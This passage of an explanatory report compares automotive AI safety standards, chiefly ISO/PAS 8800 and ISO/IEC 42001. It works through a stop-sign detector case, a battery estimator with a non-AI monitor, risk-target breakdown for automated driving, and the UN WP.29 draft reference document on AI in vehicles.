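The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 and its table of related publications mention neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894. The bibliography, which ISO sells with the full text, could still list them, so WG 14 did not necessarily ignore them. ISO/PAS 8800 is also indirectly linked to ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO recommends two other SC 42 reports for extra guidance, one on bias and one on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers to both.

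The two documents overlap most in management. ISO/PAS 8800's clause on AI safety management sets general requirements and a reference life cycle. ISO's public table of contents doesn't show what that clause requires on roles, competence or suppliers, so the entries for those three rows in the last column below are inferences. The entries for data, changes and monitoring follow the headings of ISO/PAS 8800.

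| Subject | What ISO/IEC 42001 covers | What products can share | What the team must do for each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Top management assigns responsibilities | Job descriptions and routes for raising concerns | Name who approves this detector |
| Competence | The company defines the skills it needs and keeps evidence of them | Training and its records | Check that the team understands this function and its sensors |
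| Data | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | Labelling rules and provenance records | Analyse the dataset for safety, set its requirements, then verify and validate it |
| Suppliers | Shared responsibilities, documentation and corrective action | Supplier selection and standard contract terms | Agree this part's safety requirements and review the evidence |
| Change control | Planned changes and the effects of unplanned ones | Version control and approval procedures | Validate and approve the retrained model |
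| Monitoring | Performance, event logs and outside reports of harm | Logging systems and a complaints channel | Evaluate the field risk and revisit the assurance argument |

A carmaker cannot skip the product work, because whether a dataset is adequate depends on the function it is used for. A dataset that is good enough for a parking assistant at walking pace may be quite inadequate for an emergency brake at 60 km/h. Engineers can use one company-wide system of provenance records to trace where every image came from, but only an analysis of the braking function can establish which scenes it needs.

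A carmaker can standardize more of its work with suppliers. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a vehicle as an example of a product that may contain a supplier's AI. If that AI does not perform as intended, the company should require the supplier to correct it. The carmaker can put this requirement in every contract, but each contract must still define "perform as intended".

### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that outside auditors examined a company's management system, within its stated scope, and found that it met the standard. BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV already advertise certification services in sponsored listings beside the SIST edition.

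Before relying on such a certificate, a customer should read its scope and ask for the statement of applicability. A certificate that covers only the department running a carmaker's chatbot is irrelevant to the brake. If the certificate covers the brake's developers, the statement shows which controls they apply and why they left others out.

An assessment against ISO/PAS 8800 can go much further into a product. Jama Software (2025), a vendor of engineering software, lists clauses 7 to 15 as those containing requirements. A test house that assessed a detector against all of them would examine everything from the detector's safety requirements to the plans for monitoring it on the road. It would also need evidence from the older vehicle standards, because *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025), an April notice from the testing and certification company SGS, presents the specification as a companion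 to them.

A test house could also assess only a company's development process against ISO/PAS 8800. That would show that the company has suitable procedures, but not that any particular detector is safe. Even a product assessment applies only to the version the assessors saw.

Companies may still be at an early stage in conforming to ISO/PAS 8800. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) held twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers, and six more to evaluate their proposals. Some practitioners knew the specification, but formal company-wide arrangements for conforming to it were largely absent. Twelve interviews cannot establish how common this is across the industry, but the finding is plausible because the specification was then only about eighteen months old.

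### Whether to hold both

One objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a management certificate is poor evidence of a safe product. The company chooses its own risk criteria and data-quality requirements, and it can exclude controls if it gives reasons. Two carmakers could hold the same certificate even if one accepted five times as many pedestrians its system fails to detect as the other.

Defenders of the standard can reply that safety evidence goes out of date unless a company maintains it. Someone has to read the field reports, follow up with the supplier and pay for retraining, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to assign and review that work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's interviews give this some support. The themes they identified included that a focus on safety comes from the top of a company, and that a mismatch between standards and real work makes verification more burdensome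 and leads to shortcuts. An internal audit might catch the shortcuts, but a badly run one would only add paperwork.

ISO/IEC 42001 also covers AI for which ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific guidance, such as a tool that generates test cases for the brake. As a user of that tool, the carmaker can include it in the management system, define its intended use and monitor it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give engineers a technical method for checking whether the generated test cases ever include a wheelchair.

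The reply is a good reason to manage AI properly, but it does not answer the objection about evidence. In an assurance argument, an audit record could support the claim that engineers can trace every training image to its source, but not the claim that the detector recognises wheelchair users at dusk.

How much a company gains from holding both depends on what it already has. An established carmaker with a working ISO 26262 process and a good quality system probably does much of this management work already. A software supplier new to cars may gain much more, especially if it sells AI to several industries. But if either company is building an emergency brake and can afford only one of the two, it should choose ISO/PAS 8800.

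## Who does what on one driving function, and what is left uncovered?

A stop-sign detector shows how the documents divide the work. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a January report for BSI, follows one through much of the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors SC 32. The figures are examples. The case covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that engineers deal with hardware faults and systematic faults in the computing platform elsewhere.

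The detector receives frames from a video camera. A pre-processing stage cleans up each frame and can reject it, for instance if it is too dark. The detector then draws a box around each sign and names its type. These results and information from other channels go into a database of objects around the car. A decision component uses the database to choose what the car does.

### Setting the targets

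The work starts at vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. They then work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign, based on how many signs the car is expected to meet in that distance. The system architect specifies in how many frames the car must detect a sign to respond safely. The car's maximum speed and its braking on a poor road surface determine how early it must detect the sign.

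Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector from these factors, without showing the calculation:

- **Detection.** The detector must find a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detection.** Where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this might allow false detections in 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of them.
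- **Position.** The detector must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision, and one that misplaces a sign may obey an instruction meant for traffic on another road. Even if only 1% of frames contained a false detection, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce one about every three seconds, so the decision component can't rely on a single frame.

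### Why a frame rate is not a sign rate

The safety engineers began with missed signs, but the 95% target limits missed frames. Suppose the camera captures 20 frames of each stop sign, the car stops if the detector finds the sign in at least ten of them, and the car reaches 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles. With these invented figures, three detectors that all meet the 95% target perform very differently.

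| How the missed frames are distributed | Frames detected | Signs missed | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with the same 5% chance in every frame | 95% | About 1 in 1.9 billion | Almost none |
| One sign in ten has a 50% chance of detection in each frame, and the detector always finds the rest | 95% | About 1 in 24 | About 4 |
| The detector never finds one sign in twenty and always finds the rest | 95% | 1 in 20 | 5 |

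The top row assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. In practice, neighbouring frames show the same overhanging branch or low sun, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next.

Vehicle-level engineers working under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are responsible for relating missed frames to missed signs, because that relationship depends on the decision component as well as the detector. The AI team has to supply evidence about how errors cluster. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report any part of the input space where the AI falls short, and to validate the AI system once it is integrated into the larger system. But that validation checks the AI system against the requirements allocated to it. If those include only the target of 95% of frames, all three detectors pass. The vehicle-level engineers should therefore add a target for whole signs,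 or a limit on long runs of missed frames.

### Turning the targets into a model score

ISO/PAS 8800 governs the work from here. Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, and sets a minimum of 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises how precision changes as recall rises, and mean average precision is its mean across the types of sign. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box closely enough.

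A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets the 95% target. A detector that never finds 10% of stop signs, but finds the rest without false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90 for stop signs and misses twice as many as the target allows.

The position requirement has a similar problem, because the test measures overlap in an image and the requirement sets a limit in metres. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the video to show that a box failing the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any box breaking the limit also fails the test.

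ISO/PAS 8800 requires a justification that the refined requirements are a reasonable way to achieve the original ones. An assessor who reads that justification closely should notice both problems.

The detector must also reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings and three levels of ambient light. Up to 50% of the sign may be obscured, and damage ranges from none to severe. These make 1,728 combinations, some of which could not occur.

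### Finding the data

The data requirements call for samples of every viable combination. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. If every combination were possible for every class, the team would need to cover about 74,000 cases, more than the number of images it has.

The team finds too few images of heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones. It uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then checks a random sample of the generated images. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of the resulting dataset, but ISO gives no specific guidance on the generator. The random sample should reveal frequent mistakes, but it may not reveal that the generated rain never blurs a sign the way water on a real lens does.

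The German images are also a problem because the car is for British roads. Hawkins's team removes signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lacks British signs that are not used in Germany. Another requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43. The team balances the data it has by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarding surplus speed-limit signs, but this does not meet the requirement as written.

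Germans also drive on the right, so roadside signs usually appear on the other side of the image. Hawkins checks that the German camera has the same resolution as the car's and comparable performance, but does not discuss the difference in sign position, which the dataset safety analysis should cover.

### Choosing and testing the model

The AI team starts with a neural network from an autonomous truck because it considers the driving scenes similar. It trains many candidates, keeps those that pass the internal tests, and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The team cannot settle that trade-off alone, because the right balance depends on what each error would make the car do.

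People who did not develop the model then create a separate verification dataset. They include extra images at the extremes and difficult mixtures, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. When checked with DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze perturbation of 0.5.

That figure is hard to relate to real road conditions. Hawkins requires the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog, but does not compare it with human drivers or convert the haze scale into visibility in metres. If "high" fog lies beyond 0.5, the detector meets its requirement in only part of the range. In that case, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to report this to the vehicle-level engineers. They could forbid automated driving in thicker fog, but the car would need a reliable way to recognise it.

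Hawkins presents a single iteration and stops at verification of the AI component. A full project would go on to install the detector, validate the whole system and monitor it on the road. The carmaker could only then check the original target for missed signs per 1,000 miles.

### Where the general standards come in

Hawkins does not map the case to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or the TS 22440 work, so the last two columns below are this report's own analysis. The TS 22440 entries are more tentative because they are based on the published scopes.

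| Step | Governing document | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | TS 22440 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable number of missed signs | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Add effects other than injury, but set no figure | Would probably leave this to the vehicle standards |
| Targets per frame | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Leave alone | Would probably leave this to the vehicle standards |
| Model score and conditions | ISO/PAS 8800 | Repeat the need for defined criteria, but leave the values alone | Would probably repeat, for AI inside a safety function |
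| Data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Repeat quality and provenance, and add privacy | Would probably repeat, and add requirements for the AI image generator |
| Training and selection | ISO/PAS 8800 | Add company-wide rules on approval and on reusing the truck's network | Would probably repeat |
| Verification | ISO/PAS 8800 | Repeat in general terms, and add internal audits | Would probably repeat |
| Monitoring on the road | ISO/PAS 8800 | Repeat, and add a company-wide channel for complaints | Unclear from the published scopes |

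Neither of the two teams is responsible for the frame problem, so a carmaker could use its ISO/IEC 42001 management system to assign it to a named person.

### A battery estimator with a simple monitor

In the stop-sign case, the documents mostly divide the work by stage. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) divides it by component. Its example is an AI model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

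Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 to the whole vehicle function and to every component that is not an AI model, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and the model inside it. They do not need ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras. On the same principle, ISO 26262 covers the stop-sign detector's pre-processing stage if that stage contains no AI, even though it is part of the AI system.

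The design also includes a simple non-AI monitor, which checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor because it is much easier to verify. Skoglund and colleagues point out that this fully relieves the AI of those requirements only if the monitor can intervene for every type of AI failure. In their example, the monitor cannot cover some failures, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. The AI side still has to deal with these, so they test the model with disturbed sensor inputs.

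A stop-sign detector has no equally simple monitor. Voltage and temperature provide independent evidence about a battery, but software without AI cannot easily detect that the camera system has missed a sign. A map could list known signs, but not one that a road crew put up that morning.

Dividing work by component also depends on recognising which AI matters for safety. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) warn against relying on the ISO 26262 rating alone. They examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible, unintended activation is rated "QM" (quality management) under ISO 26262, so no ASIL requirements apply.

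In their ISO 21448 analysis, the researchers still find a hazard. If the perception AI wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs steering, and the injuries could be severe. The researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high and do not measure it. Even so, their example shows that a QM rating does not rule out a functional insufficiency. A carmaker that used ASIL ratings to decide where to apply ISO/PAS 8800 could leave this AI out.

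### Who breaks down the risk target?

Hawkins does not explain the step from missed signs to frames. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) raise a similar but broader problem from the car industry in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system. That system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into testable targets for the AI, and that the older standards do not provide a way to do this for Level 3 and above.

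With less automation, the driver can correct many errors, so the carmaker can test a fairly modest target on the road. Werling and colleagues give the example of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. Once the driver stops watching, failures must be so rare that confirming their rate through road tests alone would take a large fleet many years. Engineers then have to calculate the vehicle's risk from data on its components. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on how to do this. They also argue that ISO 26262 fits perception badly, because it works by resolving every error found and no perception system can be free of errors.

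In their example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Without data on the individual sensors, supporting the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops by the complete car, or about a hundred times as many encounters.

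The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, as with the stop-sign frames. If fog made the same two sensors fail together once in 1,000 encounters, the car would fail about 90 times as often as calculated. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and examine dependence separately in their framework.

Defenders of ISO/PAS 8800 can reply that it leaves vehicle-level work to other standards by design. An AI specification that set its own vehicle-level criteria could conflict with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and the acceptable number of missed signs should not depend on whether the detector uses AI. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe how a carmaker can use ISO 21448 to choose an overall criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and break it down into measurable targets for different types of driving scenario.

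The reply is right about where the work belongs, but it does not help an engineer who has a target for a scenario and needs one for a camera. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to ISO 21448 than to ISO/PAS 8800. WG 14's planned report on AI safety metrics could at most offer examples.

### The United Nations working group

Regulators are also trying to combine these sources. An informal working group on AI at WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, is drafting a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. The group's April 2026 catalogue covers 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's papers. They range from poor specification and poisoned training data to a model that becomes outdated as conditions change. For each risk, the catalogue lists ways to manage it from ISO/PAS 8800, the EU AI Act, the AI Risk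 Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other sources.

The catalogue followed the stages of an AI system's life. The United Kingdom proposed adding six risks that arise from the organisation around it:

- weak governance of AI safety
- unclear roles and competencies
- too little independence between development and verification
- safety processes that degrade over time
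- poor management of changes
- poor management of suppliers

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with most of these subjects, and the group included it in its literature review. GlobalAutoRegs records that OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, wanted to merge the organisational risks with those affecting the whole life cycle. The version that went to WP.29 in June contains seven such risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. They include inadequate governance and "process drift", so at least part of the British proposal survived.

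WP.29 has not adopted the document, which was still unfinished in June according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. The group received a one-year extension and must now submit a formal version for the June 2027 session. In July its chairs supported a proposal to move the table of practices for each risk to an annex and discuss recurring ideas by theme in the main text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. GlobalAutoRegs shows that by September the group had an updated draft and a form for requesting changes, with further meetings planned into January 2027.

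That June, WP.29 approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations require a safety case and a safety management system, and that the manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. If the stop-sign detector were part of a fully autonomous driving system, the carmaker could use its ISO/PAS 8800 assurance argument in that safety case.

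The AI reference document will probably be less demanding. In May, Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements on datasets, test criteria and thresholds, along with an analysis of AI risks that existing standards do not cover. The American carmakers' association, AAPC, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation. Later drafting guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is closer to AAPC's position, since drafters are to keep the language conceptual and avoid prescriptive guidance. The reference document is therefore unlikely to give carmakers an acceptable number of missed stop signs, or a way to convert that number into a per-frame target.
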